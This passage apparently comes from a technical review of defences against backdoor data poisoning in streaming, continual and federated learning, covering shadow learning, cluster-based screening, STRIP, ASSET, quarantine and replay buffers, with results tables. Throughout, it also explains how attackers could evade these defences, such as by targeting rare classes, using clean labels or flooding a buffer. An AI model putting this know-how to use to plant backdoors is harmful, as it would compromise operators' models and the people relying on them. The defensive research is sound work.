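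### When the filter has a guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter works under idealised conditions. The clean and malicious feature vectors must each follow a Gaussian distribution. Let μ_c and μ_p be their means and Σ_c the covariance of the clean vectors. The distance between the groups, measured relative to the spread of the clean vectors, is

ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2) (μ_p − μ_c)‖

Let α be the malicious share, and let ξ, which must be below 1, limit the variance of the malicious vectors relative to the clean ones. The guarantee requires that α is small enough and that

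ρ ≥ c √(log(1/α) + ξ)

and that the number of clients in a round is on the order of d²/α³, where d is the number of features. This leaves out logarithmic factors. If the conditions hold, the malicious share after filtering is at most a constant times αᵐ, with a probability of 90%. The exponent m can be any positive whole number, but the constants, including c in the condition on ρ, depend on it.

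The condition on distance changes slowly as attackers become rarer. If we leave out c and ξ, its right-hand side rises from about 1.4 to about 1.9 as the malicious share falls from 15% to 3%.

The experiments used far fewer clients than the theorem requires. With 15% malicious clients and 32 features, the number the researchers kept when testing SPECTRE on its own, d²/α³ is about 300,000, but the server selected only 50 clients per round. The theorem therefore explains why the filter can work, but not the measured results.

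A second result is that early stopping prevents a two-layer network from learning the backdoor if the clean data forms well-separated clusters and the poisoned share is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 2.8%. If 15% of clients are malicious, the filter would have to remove most of them before this guarantee applied.

### How well shadow learning worked

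In the 12,000-round experiments with 3% malicious clients, shadow learning kept the ASR at 3% or less on all four data sets. Wang and colleagues also ran shorter experiments of 1,200 rounds with larger malicious shares, in which every client had a similar mix of images. The table compares shadow learning with SPECTRE applied to the clients' average feature vectors in every round:

| Data set | Malicious clients | ASR with SPECTRE | ASR with shadow learning |
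|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| EMNIST | 45% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 79.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15% | 55.2% | 7.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

Shadow learning uses SPECTRE as its filter, so the improvement comes from when the server filters and how long it trains on the filtered data. An attack success rate of about 20% at the highest malicious share, 45%, would still be a serious problem, but that share is an extreme case for most services.

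The results depend on what clients reveal. Average features for the target label may be too sensitive to share, so the researchers also tested a user-level version, in which each client sends one average over all its images. On EMNIST, this version had an attack success rate of 2.2% with 15% malicious clients when all clients had similar images. When the researchers divided the images by writer, the rate rose to 57.2%, compared with 3.1% for the version that used target-label averages.

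The difference comes from which images are averaged. In the test with similar clients, all ten of a malicious client's images labelled "1" were poisoned, so the average for that label came entirely from poisoned images. Averaging over all 100 images dilutes the effect by a factor of ten. The diluted effect may still be visible if clients are otherwise alike, but averages also differ between clients who write different digits in different styles. In another test, where each client had images of only four randomly chosen classes, the attack success rate with the user-level version reached 67.6%.

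The tested version of the filter would not work under secure aggregation, which hides each client's contribution from the server. The researchers also tried adding noise to everything clients send. A moderate amount left accuracy on EMNIST at about 99.5% and the defence still worked, but this did not test whether the server could run the defence without seeing individual contributions.

Changes in the data can also defeat the defence. In one test with 15% malicious clients, honest clients gradually received fewer images of the target digit while malicious ones kept all of theirs. Poisoned images eventually made up 64% of the images with that label, and the ASR rose to 74.6%. The server had detected the change and started a new shadow model as intended, but the poisoned images were no longer a minority of their class. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the ASR to 33.8% and lowered accuracy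 by about one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues also assume that malicious clients follow the training procedure and alter only their data, and they suggest that trusted hardware could enforce this. In one additional test, attackers changed their training objective to make poisoned features look more like clean ones, and the attack success rate on EMNIST stayed at about 7% or less. The test did not cover clients that send an arbitrary update or a false average.

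### Current data and old tasks

Wang and colleagues want a model that performs well on current data as the distribution changes. They distinguish this from continual learning, where a model must also perform well on data it saw earlier. Restarting the shadow model suits their goal because clients can supply current data for the new one.

Restarting the shadow model creates a problem for a learner that must remember old tasks. In the road-sign example, suppose all the genuine stop signs arrived in an early task. When a stop sign with a sticker appears later, the backbone predicts "speed limit" and the shadow model's prediction determines the answer. A shadow model that started after the early task was never trained on a stop sign, so it could avoid the backdoor and still give the wrong answer.

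## Which poisoned samples can be caught on arrival?

If a learner rejects a poisoned sample before training on it, there is nothing to undo later. But Abad and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the defences they reviewed act before training, either on their own or together with later steps. Nearly 60% deal with a model after training.

A defender can easily reject a sample on arrival if its label does not belong in the current data. Frozen features may also help the defender detect other false labels, but a clean-label poisoned sample may look normal.

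### Screening one task at a time

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues published a method that screens each task before the learner trains on it. Its frozen extractor is ViT-B/16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and the small module added for each task classifies images using the frozen features. The procedure for a new task is as follows:

1. Mark every sample as suspicious if its label is not one of the task's classes.
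2. Compute the frozen features of the remaining samples and scale each feature vector to length 1.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
4. Keep the cluster whose samples lie further from their centre on average. Mark the more compact cluster as suspicious.
5. Train the new module on the samples that were kept, for five epochs.
6. Give each suspicious sample a new label, using the prediction of whichever module is most confident. This can be a module from an earlier task.
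7. Readmit the sample if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a typical sample of the new class.
8. Train the new module for one more epoch on the kept and readmitted samples together.

The fourth step assumes that a shared trigger makes poisoned samples resemble one another, while genuine pictures of a class vary more. The method compares how spread out the clusters are, so it could reject the poisoned samples even if they outnumber the clean ones. Activation clustering, by contrast, often treats the smaller cluster as suspicious.

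The gradient check is simpler than it sounds. Let h be the vector that enters the module's final layer, and let p be the probability that the module gives to the new label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class y is

(p − 1)h

The factor p − 1 is negative for every sample, so the angle between two gradients is the same as the angle between their vectors h, apart from rounding errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. In one of their plots, the gradient score separated the suspicious samples better than a distance between frozen features did, but h also includes features that the new module has learned, which may explain the difference.

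### What the exceptions let through

Since k-means splits even a clean class in two, the method keeps some classes whole to avoid deleting good data.

The method does not split classes with fewer than ten samples. This rarely matters in a task with thousands of images, but a window of 500 images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 holds only about five per class. The method would split almost none of those classes, so only the label check would remain.

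The other exception covers balanced splits. The method keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster has more than 35% of the samples and the class is at most 1.5 times the median size. Without this rule, a class with two natural groups, such as cats indoors and cats outdoors, could lose nearly half its images.

The size limit matters because false labels make the target class larger. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of a CIFAR-100 task with 5,000 images and labels all 250 poisoned images as one of the task's ten classes. About 25 of them already belonged to that class. The class now has 725 images, 34.5% of them poisoned, and is 1.53 times as large as each of the others. If k-means separates the poisoned images perfectly, the exception does not apply, although both figures are close to the limits.

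Other attacks would meet the conditions. A clean-label attack does not enlarge the class, so the method would keep the whole class if between 35% and 65% of its images were poisoned. The same can happen when the target class is small. If it has 300 genuine images while the others have 500, an attacker can add 200 poisoned ones, which brings the class to a normal size and makes it 40% poisoned.

K-means may also split the class in the wrong place. In the idealised example used earlier, 5% of a class is poisoned, and the mean of the poisoned samples lies 3 standard deviations from the clean mean. Even with unlimited data, the best two-way split puts about 41% of the class in the smaller cluster, including almost all the poisoned samples and many clean ones. Since 41% is above the limit, the method would keep the whole class. For k-means to isolate the poisoned 5%, the two means would have to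 be at least 4.5 to 5 standard deviations apart.

Lin and colleagues offer a proof that the two clusters match the clean and poisoned groups if the distance Δ between their true centres satisfies

Δ > 2(σ_c √(2 log(2/ρ)/m_c) + σ_p √(2 log(2/ρ)/m_p))

where σ_c and σ_p limit the spread of the clean and poisoned groups, m_c and m_p are their sizes, and ρ is the permitted probability of failure. The proof also assumes that Δ is larger than σ_c + σ_p. It bounds the error in each group's centre as if the defender already knew which samples belonged to it, but k-means has to work that out. The right-hand side of the condition also shrinks towards zero as the groups grow. With a single feature and enough samples, the idealised example meets both conditions, yet k-means does not separate the groups. The proof therefore does not establish that the clustering works.

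### How well the method worked

The experiments used CIFAR-10 in five tasks, CIFAR-100 in ten and Tiny ImageNet in twenty, with 5% of each task poisoned. The attacks were BadNets, the attack by Guo and colleagues that targets a single task, and CBACL, an attack designed for continual learners. Lin and colleagues report these results, measured after the last task:

| Data set | Clean accuracy without poison | BadNets: accuracy / ASR | Single-task attack: accuracy / ASR | CBACL: accuracy / ASR |
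|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.30% | 99.10% / 0.37% | 99.02% / 0.31% | 99.17% / 0.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.20% | 90.94% / 0.07% | 92.15% / 0.12% | 91.50% / 0.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 93.45% | 91.19% / 0.15% | 92.05% / 1.20% | 91.80% / 0.50% |

These results are much better than those of the 11 comparison methods, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single training run. The new method trained for six epochs per task, while the training settings list one epoch for the other methods. Some results are also hard to explain. On CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning reached 39.19% clean accuracy when trained on clean data and 74.44% when trained on data poisoned with BadNets. Two methods have identical results for CBACL on Tiny ImageNet (54.17% accuracy and 43.91% ASR), which may be a copying error.

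Switching off parts of the method gives a better comparison. Lin and colleagues repeated this test with three random seeds, using BadNets on CIFAR-100. With the task modules but no screening, the average ASR was 27.54% and the average clean accuracy was 89.87%. With the full method, the average ASR was 0.08% and the average clean accuracy was 91.16%. The screening therefore had a large effect in this setting.

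However, 27.54% is low for an undefended model, since BadNets often exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because the frozen network's features respond only weakly to the trigger. The attack was evidently also weak against gradient episodic memory (GEM), a replay method with no defence against backdoors, which had an ASR of just 2.45% in the CIFAR-100 test.

A second test added the parts of the method one at a time:

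| Parts in use | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Label check and clustering | 55.68% | 3.22% |
| + training on the kept samples first | 61.78% | 1.19% |
| + relabelling and readmission | 90.67% | 1.47% |
| + choosing a module by nearest class prototype | 90.21% | 0.07% |

The low accuracy in the first row suggests that clustering rejected many useful clean images. This can happen because the method rejects the more compact cluster, even when it is the larger one. If a clean class splits 70/30, the method may keep only 30% of the images.

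Relabelling seems to fix this, but its benefit is uncertain because, in the test with three seeds, the version without relabelling reached 91.36% accuracy, slightly more than the full method. Choosing modules differently does not seem to explain the gap of about 30 points, since that step changed accuracy by only half a point in the table. Lin and colleagues note that the two tests were separate, and they do not combine the figures.

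The last row concerns how the trained learner chooses a module for a new input, not arriving training samples. Earlier rows use the most confident module, so an attacker can steer an image to a module that is very confident about the target label. The full method uses the module with the nearest class prototype.

### Did the label check do most of the work?

A backdoor can have the same target label throughout the stream. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues set the target label to class 0, which belongs to the first task. Poisoned samples in the other four tasks then have a label that their task does not allow, so the label check catches all of them without clustering.

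The paper describes the target in its main experiments only as a predefined class. If that class was the same for every task, the label check alone would have caught 80% of the poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, 90% in CIFAR-100 and 95% in Tiny ImageNet. The clustering would have mattered for only one task in each data set. The routing would also have helped, because an image from a later task would usually go to a module that had hardly trained on the target label.

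An attacker could avoid the label check by choosing a label from the current task. They would need to know or guess the task's classes, which is easy if the operator has asked contributors for pictures of particular things. The check also has no effect on a stream where any class can appear at any time.

The experiments provide little evidence about clean-label attacks, since all three attacks changed the labels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that screening may work less well if a poisoned sample's features stay close to those of its class, and that they did not test every kind of attacker who adapts to the defence.

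*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that frozen features can be a problem. Clean and poisoned samples overlapped more in the features of pretrained networks adapted to new data than in those of networks trained from scratch. In one test, the researchers trained only the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Activation clustering found just 8.4% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack. The poisoned images probably made up about half of their class, which makes it hard to identify the poisoned cluster by size, but the overlap would be a problem for other clustering methods too.

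Despite these weaknesses, the approach is useful for a stream because it does not need a model that already contains the backdoor. The frozen network never trains on the incoming data, so it can reject the first poisoned sample as easily as the thousandth if the sample has an impossible label or unusual features.

### Judging one sample at a time

Some tests need no other incoming samples. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one that exploits the strength of a trigger. If a trigger works on any image, it should still work when the defender blends an image containing it with another.

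Suppose a network has learned to classify any digit with a small white square as a 7. The defender takes an 8 with a square in the corner and blends it in turn with a 5, a 3 and a 0. The network still predicts 7 every time. When the defender does the same with an ordinary 8, the predictions vary.

To measure this, the defender blends the input x with N clean images and calculates the average entropy of the network's predictions:

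H(x) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the nth blended image. Low entropy means that the network remains confident whatever the defender blends in, which suggests a trigger. To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for known clean images and chooses how many of them the test may wrongly reject.

In the original tests, Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the test missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger and none of the CIFAR-10 images with either of two triggers. For a small traffic-sign classifier, ten blended images were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

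*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the idea beyond images. Its method alters each input in several ways and measures how much the predicted class varies. It needs only the model's output. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words. The prediction should stay the same as long as the trigger remains.

STRIP works only on a model that already contains the backdoor, because a trigger, such as a square in the corner of an image, does not control the predictions of a clean network. This is not a problem in its intended use, which is screening inputs to a trained model. If a learner uses STRIP to screen training data, however, the poisoned samples that first create the backdoor will pass. Once the backdoor works, STRIP can reject later poisoned samples and stop users from activating the backdoor.

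If STRIP blocks all further poison, training on clean data may gradually weaken the backdoor. As the trigger loses its effect, STRIP would become less able to recognise it, and new poisoned samples could get through and strengthen the backdoor again. Nobody seems to have tested this cycle in a stream. The defender would also have to update the threshold regularly, because the entropy for clean images changes as the model learns.

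When poison is rare, even a test with a small error rate can discard more clean samples than poisoned ones. If 10 of 10,000 arriving samples are poisoned and the test rejects 1% of clean ones, it will discard about 100 clean samples to catch at most 10 poisoned ones. This loss may be acceptable for common classes, but less so if the rejected samples are mostly rare or unusual.

STRIP also depends on a trigger that works on almost any input. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that worked mainly on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropy of triggered and clean images still differed on average, but a defender without examples of triggered images could not reliably tell them apart. The researchers considered such triggers outside the scope of their method.

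STRIP performed much worse in later tests when it was used to find poisoned samples in a training set. Pan and colleagues found that it caught only 25.4% of images poisoned with BadNets in CIFAR-10, and the ASR was still 76.9% after retraining without the rejected images. STRIP used a network that had already trained on the images being checked, whereas a streaming learner could check each sample before training on it. Pan and colleagues also used different networks and triggers from the 2019 tests. Their results do not establish how well STRIP would work on arriving samples, but they show that its original error rates cannot be assumed to hold in other settings.

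### Comparing arrivals with a small trusted set

A defender who has some samples known to be clean can compare the new data with them. This could help when most of a window is poisoned and the defender cannot tell from the window alone which group is normal.

ASSET, proposed by Pan and colleagues, trains a detector network by repeatedly lowering a loss on the trusted samples and then raising it on the incoming data. Clean incoming samples resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned samples are affected mainly by the second step, so they end up with a high loss.

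The trusted samples do not need labels. For the first step, ASSET uses the variance of the network's outputs,

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

where k is the number of classes, fᵢ is the output for class i before it becomes a probability, and f̄ is the average of these outputs. Lowering L makes the network equally uncertain about every class. For labelled incoming data, the second step uses the ordinary classification loss.

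This simple version fails when poison is rare, because clean samples dominate the second step. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner search that picks out the most suspicious samples in each batch, so that the second step applies only to those. The search uses features from a model trained on the poisoned data. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ASSET found 39.0% of the poisoned images without the inner search and 99.5% with it. With 20% poisoned, ASSET found 96.6% without the search.

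In practice, ASSET therefore needs a model that already contains the backdoor unless a large share of the data is poisoned. Confusion training, which also uses a trusted set, instead trains a network on the incoming data together with clean samples that have random labels. The random labels make it harder for the network to learn ordinary features, but the trigger still predicts the target label. The network therefore continues to predict the labels of poisoned samples correctly, which identifies them. According to Pan and colleagues, the method requires at least 2,000 labeled trusted samples, although they gave it 1,000 in their own comparison.

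The table shows the share of poisoned training images each method found in CIFAR-10, according to Pan and colleagues:

| Attack and share poisoned | STRIP | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets), 5% | 25.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Pattern blended over the image, 5% | 17.3% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Slightly warped image, 10% | 5.1% | 95.8% | 90.7% |
| Different trigger for each image, 1% | 68.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
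| Clean labels, simple trigger, 1% | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Clean labels, hidden trigger, 1% | 63.4% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Clean labels, optimised trigger, 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 92.0% |
| *Average share of clean images rejected* | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.5% |

Narcissus, the attack in the second-to-last row, used only 25 poisoned images but had an ASR of 99.7% without a defence. Its trigger is designed to resemble the strongest natural features of the target class, so a network cannot easily learn one without the other. After ASSET removed 92% of the poisoned images, retraining reduced the ASR to 9.7%.

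ASSET also worked with very different amounts of poison. It missed none of the 25 BadNets images in one CIFAR-10 test. When 25,000 images, half the training set, were poisoned, it missed four, while confusion training missed all 25,000.

In these tests, the detector had the whole training set of 50,000 images. A window of 500 with 1% poison would contain five poisoned images, which may be too few for the inner search to concentrate on. The method is also slow. For CIFAR-10, training the poisoned model and running the detector each took 30 minutes on one older graphics card. That might be fast enough for a model updated every two hours, but not for one updated every minute.

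### Keeping the trusted set clean and current

The trusted set can be very small. With ten trusted images, one from each class, Pan and colleagues still found 98.2% of the BadNets images and rejected only 1.0% of the clean ones. A person could check ten images by hand, although looking at them would not reveal an invisible trigger.

Contamination of the trusted set is a more serious problem. One poisoned image in a trusted set of 1,000 reduced the share of poison found from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten reduced it to 0.16%. If 1% of a stream is poisoned, 1,000 samples drawn from it at random will include ten poisoned ones on average, so the trusted set needs to come from a separate source.

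Detection can also fail if the trusted set no longer resembles the new data. Pan and colleagues tested this by using images from other data sets as the trusted set for CIFAR-10. ASSET found 98.6% of the poisoned images when the trusted images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different classes, and 87.3% when they came from STL-10. When the trusted images were traffic signs, it found no poisoned images and rejected every clean one.

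A trusted set from an earlier task may therefore work for new classes if the pictures are of the same general kind. But if the stream moves from photographs to drawings, the detector might reject all the drawings as poison. An operator who sees the rejection rate jump cannot tell from that alone whether an attack has started or the trusted set is outdated.

An attacker who knows the details of the detector can also design samples to fool it. When Pan and colleagues gave the attacker the trusted set and the exact design of the networks, ASSET found only 60.6% of the BadNets images, and the ASR after retraining was 58.3%. Attackers who knew the method and the data but not the network design did much worse. An operator could change the network design from time to time, but relying entirely on keeping it secret would be risky.

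### Quarantine before training

The operator can hold new samples in quarantine until there are enough to compare, rather than test each one immediately. The learner then trains only on the samples that pass. The experiments of Lin and colleagues come closest to testing this idea, because their learner receives a complete task of 5,000 to 10,000 CIFAR images before it begins training.

How long the quarantine has to last depends on the attack and the test. For spectral signatures, the threshold for small samples described earlier can be turned around to give the number of samples of one class at which poison begins to show:

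n ≈ d / (p²(1 − p)²s⁴)

Here d is the number of features, p is the poisoned share of the class, and s is the distance between the clean and poisoned means in standard deviations. Halving the poisoned share means the quarantine must be about four times as large.

The next table applies this to the idealised example, with 512 features and a shift of 3 standard deviations. It assumes a stream of 10,000 images a day from ten equally common classes. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and takes up about 150 kilobytes uncompressed.

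| Poisoned share of the class | Images of that class needed | Total images held | Delay | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,800 | 28,000 | 3 days | 4 GB |
| 2% | 16,500 | 165,000 | 17 days | 25 GB |
| 1% | 64,000 | 640,000 | 64 days | 96 GB |

The storage is cheap, and compression would reduce it further, but a two-month delay would defeat the purpose of many streaming systems. Even a short delay could be a problem for Cursor's Tab model, whose data becomes outdated with each update. Privacy rules may limit how long samples can be quarantined. A federated server has no samples to quarantine.

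The operator could release common classes early and hold rare ones for longer. But a class that makes up 0.1% of the stream would take 280 days to reach 2,800 images at this rate. Eventually, the operator has to discard those samples, have a person check them, or train on them without a proper test. An attacker who knows that rare classes are eventually released untested would have a reason to choose one as the target.

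Quarantine can also provide the backdoored model that STRIP and ASSET need. The operator trains a temporary copy of the learner repeatedly on the quarantined samples and uses it to check them. The operator then deletes the copy, along with any backdoor it learned, and trains the real learner on the samples that passed.

This works only if the quarantine contains enough poison to teach the copy the backdoor. In the earlier example, the attack needed 50 poisoned samples, but each window of 500 contained only five. A copy trained on one window might learn nothing unusual, so all five could pass, and the same could happen in each later window. A quarantine of 5,000 samples would contain about 50 poisoned ones from the start.

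Starting the copy from the real learner's current weights should help, because the copy would then include any part of the backdoor that had already built up. After several windows, a few more poisoned samples might be enough to make the trigger work in the copy before it works in the real learner. By then, the real learner would already have trained on the samples from earlier windows, and no one has measured how much warning this method would give.

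## What can a replay buffer reveal, and what harm can it do?

A replay buffer gives a defender some old samples to inspect, but if any of them are poisoned, the learner keeps training on them. How much the buffer helps or harms depends on how the learner chooses what to store.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a random selection of a stream whose length nobody knows in advance. For a buffer of M samples, the learner does the following:

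1. Store the first M samples.
2. When the nth sample arrives, store it with probability M/n. Otherwise, discard it.
3. To make room for a new sample, remove one of the stored samples at random.

After N samples, each one is in the buffer with probability M/N. To see why, suppose that each of the first n − 1 samples is in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). The nth sample enters with probability M/n, and if it does, it replaces any particular stored sample with probability 1/M. A stored sample therefore stays in the buffer with probability 1 − 1/n, so each earlier sample is in the buffer after this step with probability M/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = M/n.

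Suppose 50,000 images have arrived, 1% of them poisoned, and the buffer holds 500. The buffer contains five poisoned images on average, and the probability that it contains none is less than 0.7%.

Five poisoned images are too few for a covariance test. If the stream has ten equally common classes, the buffer also holds about 50 genuine images with the target label. With 512 features, the threshold described earlier implies that the poisoned images would have to lie about 6 standard deviations from the clean ones for the test to detect them. In the full set of 50,000 images, about 1.9 standard deviations would be enough.

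A defender can still estimate the size of an attack from a random selection if they have another reliable way to recognise poisoned images. If they find five among the 500, the 95% confidence interval for the whole stream runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or roughly 160 to 1,160 images. If they find none, the stream could still contain up to about 300. Some attacks need only 50, and the buffer would contain none of those about 60% of the time.

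### Repeated exposure

A single-pass learner trains on most samples once, but it can train on a stored sample many times. If it draws 32 samples from a fixed buffer of 500 at every step, it trains on each one about

10,000 × 32 / 500 = 640

times in 10,000 steps. The five poisoned images are then used 3,200 times in total, although the stream contained only 500 poisoned images.

This assumes that the buffer does not change. If 32 new clean images also arrive at every step, reservoir sampling replaces the poisoned ones over time. Over 10,000 steps, the expected number of poisoned images in the buffer falls from 5 to 0.7, and the learner replays poisoned images about 1,000 times. A buffer that reserves space for each class may keep them longer, because images of new classes cannot take all the space.

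On average, the poisoned share of the replayed data starts at 1%, the same as in the stream. The main danger is that poisoned images continue to be replayed after the attacker has stopped. However, repeating one poisoned image 640 times may do less harm than training on 640 different ones, because the network may memorise the image without learning to recognise the trigger elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues warn that a contaminated buffer may reinforce a backdoor, but the replay method GEM had a very low attack success rate (ASR) in their CIFAR-100 test. Replay can also help a backdoor survive when the buffer contains no poison, as happened when Cui and colleagues replayed entirely clean film reviews in their language-model experiments.

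### Which samples should the learner keep?

Many learners choose their stored samples more deliberately. Class-mean selection keeps a set of samples whose average features are close to the class average. Diversity-seeking selection keeps samples that differ from one another, so the buffer covers more of the variation within a class.

Two simplified rules show how this choice can affect a backdoor. In the idealised example, 5% of a class is poisoned and the network computes 512 features. Suppose the learner keeps a tenth of the class:

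| Samples kept | Poisoned share of the buffer, shift of 3 standard deviations | Poisoned share of the buffer, shift of 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5% | 5% |
| The tenth closest to the class mean | 3% | Almost none |
| The tenth furthest from the class mean | 7.5% | 43% |

The choice matters a great deal with the larger shift but little with the smaller one, where ordinary variation across 512 features accounts for most of the distance from the mean. Real class-mean methods may let in more poison than the table shows. Herding, for example, chooses samples whose average matches the class mean, which the poison has already moved.

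There is experimental evidence on selection rules for wrong labels. Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, give each sample a score and drop the one with the highest score when the buffer is full:

S = (1 − α)ℓ + αs

Here ℓ is the loss on the sample, and s is the average similarity between its features and those of stored samples with the same label. The first term removes samples the network finds hard to fit, which are often mislabelled. The second removes near-duplicates. The parameter α sets the balance between the two. With a buffer of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the learner reached these accuracies:

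| α | 20% of labels wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.5% | 57.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| 1.0 (diversity only) | 26.1% | 19.4% | 19.3% |

Accuracy collapsed once diversity had more weight than loss, because unusual samples are often mislabeled. But another diversity-seeking method in the same study, rainbow memory, did better than random selection. With 40% of labels wrong, it reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for reservoir sampling.

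These results may not apply to backdoors. The loss on a poisoned sample falls once the network has learned the trigger, so a rule that favours low-loss samples could keep poison out of the buffer early in the attack but let it in later. The similarity term might help then, because the network may represent samples with the same trigger almost identically.

### Testing stored samples again

If some poisoned samples are in the buffer, the defender can test them again with a later version of the model, which may have learned the trigger by then. This partly solves the timing problem of single-pass learners, but only for the samples the learner kept. In the example above, the defender cannot retest the other 495 poisoned images.

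Some tests check stored samples one at a time, so they work even on a small buffer. One of these is STRIP, the image-blending test, which needs a model that has learned the backdoor. At the speed Gao and colleagues measured for a small classifier, checking a buffer of 500 samples would take about 3 seconds, so the defender could do it regularly. Any poisoned images found this way would also give the defender examples of the trigger and the target label.

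Replay can make other tests less reliable. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, trained a learner on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and tracked the loss on stored images from the first task. With ordinary replay, mislabelled images soon had about the same loss as correctly labelled ones. When they paused replay, the loss on mislabelled images rose sharply while the loss on correctly labelled ones stayed low.

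Their method, Alternate Experience Replay, uses this difference. In some epochs, the learner trains on the current task together with the buffer, without changing the buffer. In the others, it trains only on the current task and updates the buffer while the difference in loss is visible. At the end of each epoch without replay, it restores the weights from the start of that epoch, so the forgetting is temporary.

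The method also allows only the quarter of each batch with the lowest loss into the buffer. To make room, the learner tends to remove high-loss samples from the current task, because they may be mislabelled, or low-loss samples from earlier tasks, because they are easy and so less useful for replay.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, the two parts together reached 38.6% accuracy, against 14.6% for ordinary replay. A learner that trained on all the tasks at once, with the same wrong labels, reached 38.5%. But the method went through each task 50 times, so it suits a learner that can hold a complete task, not one that sees each window only once.

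It is uncertain whether pausing replay would expose a backdoor. The network has to memorise each randomly mislabelled image separately, but poisoned images share a trigger, so each one reinforces what the network learned from the others. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor faded only slowly during clean training. If poisoned samples are still arriving in the current task, the learner may not forget the backdoor at all while replay is paused.

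The storage rule could increase the share of poisoned samples in the buffer. Suppose 1% of a batch is poisoned and the network has already learned the trigger, so that all the poisoned samples are in the quarter with the lowest loss. They then make up 4% of the samples that can enter the buffer. But the rule for earlier tasks would tend to remove these low-loss samples once their task is over. Millunzi and colleagues tested the method on label noise, so the net effect on a backdoor is unknown.

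*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) considers a sample's neighbours as well as the loss, because when labels may be wrong, a rising loss could mean that the learner is forgetting either something true or something false. In single-pass tests, this improved three replay methods when label noise was moderate or high. But poisoned samples could be one another's neighbours, and would then seem to confirm each other's labels.

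### Self-Purified Replay

A learner can also filter samples before it stores them for the long term. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, do this with two buffers. A delayed buffer holds new samples temporarily, and a purified buffer holds those that are probably labelled correctly. When the delayed buffer is full, the system proceeds as follows:

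1. Train a network, called the expert, on the images in the delayed buffer without using their labels. The expert learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images.
2. For each label, build a graph in which every sample is a point and the connection between two samples is as strong as the similarity of their features.
3. Calculate each sample's centrality, which is high if the sample is strongly connected to others that are themselves central.
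4. Fit two overlapping groups to the centrality scores. The probability that a sample belongs to the group with the higher scores is its estimated probability of having a correct label. To make this estimate more reliable, repeat the calculation on several randomly thinned versions of the graph.
5. Admit samples to the purified buffer according to these probabilities. If it is full, remove the samples least likely to be correct.
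6. Train a second network, called the base network, on the images in both buffers, again without labels. Then empty the delayed buffer.

When the system needs to classify something, it copies the base network, adds an output layer and trains the copy on the labelled samples in the purified buffer.

With 20% of labels wrong, the filter removed 96.0% of the wrong labels on MNIST and 75.5% on CIFAR-10. With 60% wrong, it removed 93.0% and 54.3%. The delayed buffers held only 300 and 500 images, so the filter can work on small windows. With 20% of labels wrong, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 43.9%, compared with 19.6% for replay with reservoir sampling and 84.7% for a network trained on all the data at once with correct labels.

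This design could help against backdoors with false labels. The expert trains without labels, so it cannot learn that a trigger predicts one, and falsely labelled images should stand out from the start. The delayed buffer also acts as a short quarantine.

The classifier learns which label goes with which image only from the purified buffer, and each new copy learns this from scratch. If the filter caught three quarters of the poisoned samples, a purified buffer of 500 from a stream with 1% poison would contain about one poisoned sample. The effect of missed samples would not build up in the output layer from round to round, as it does in a classifier that trains continuously, but they could still influence the base network, which keeps its weights.

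The main obstacle is the assumption that correctly labelled samples form the largest cluster in each class. This assumption can hold even with 60% label noise if the errors are spread evenly. In a data set with ten equally common classes, 40% of the images labelled "deer" would be deer, and each of the other nine classes would make up less than 7%. If 60% of the images labelled "deer" were instead trucks with the same trigger, the trucks would be the largest cluster, and the filter would probably keep them and reject the deer. An attacker could try this by sending many poisoned samples while the delayed buffer is filling.

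The filter would probably also miss clean-label attacks, because it looks for images that do not fit their labels.

### Generated replay

With deep generative replay, a defender can inspect only a generator's imitations of old samples, and these may differ from the originals in ways that matter.

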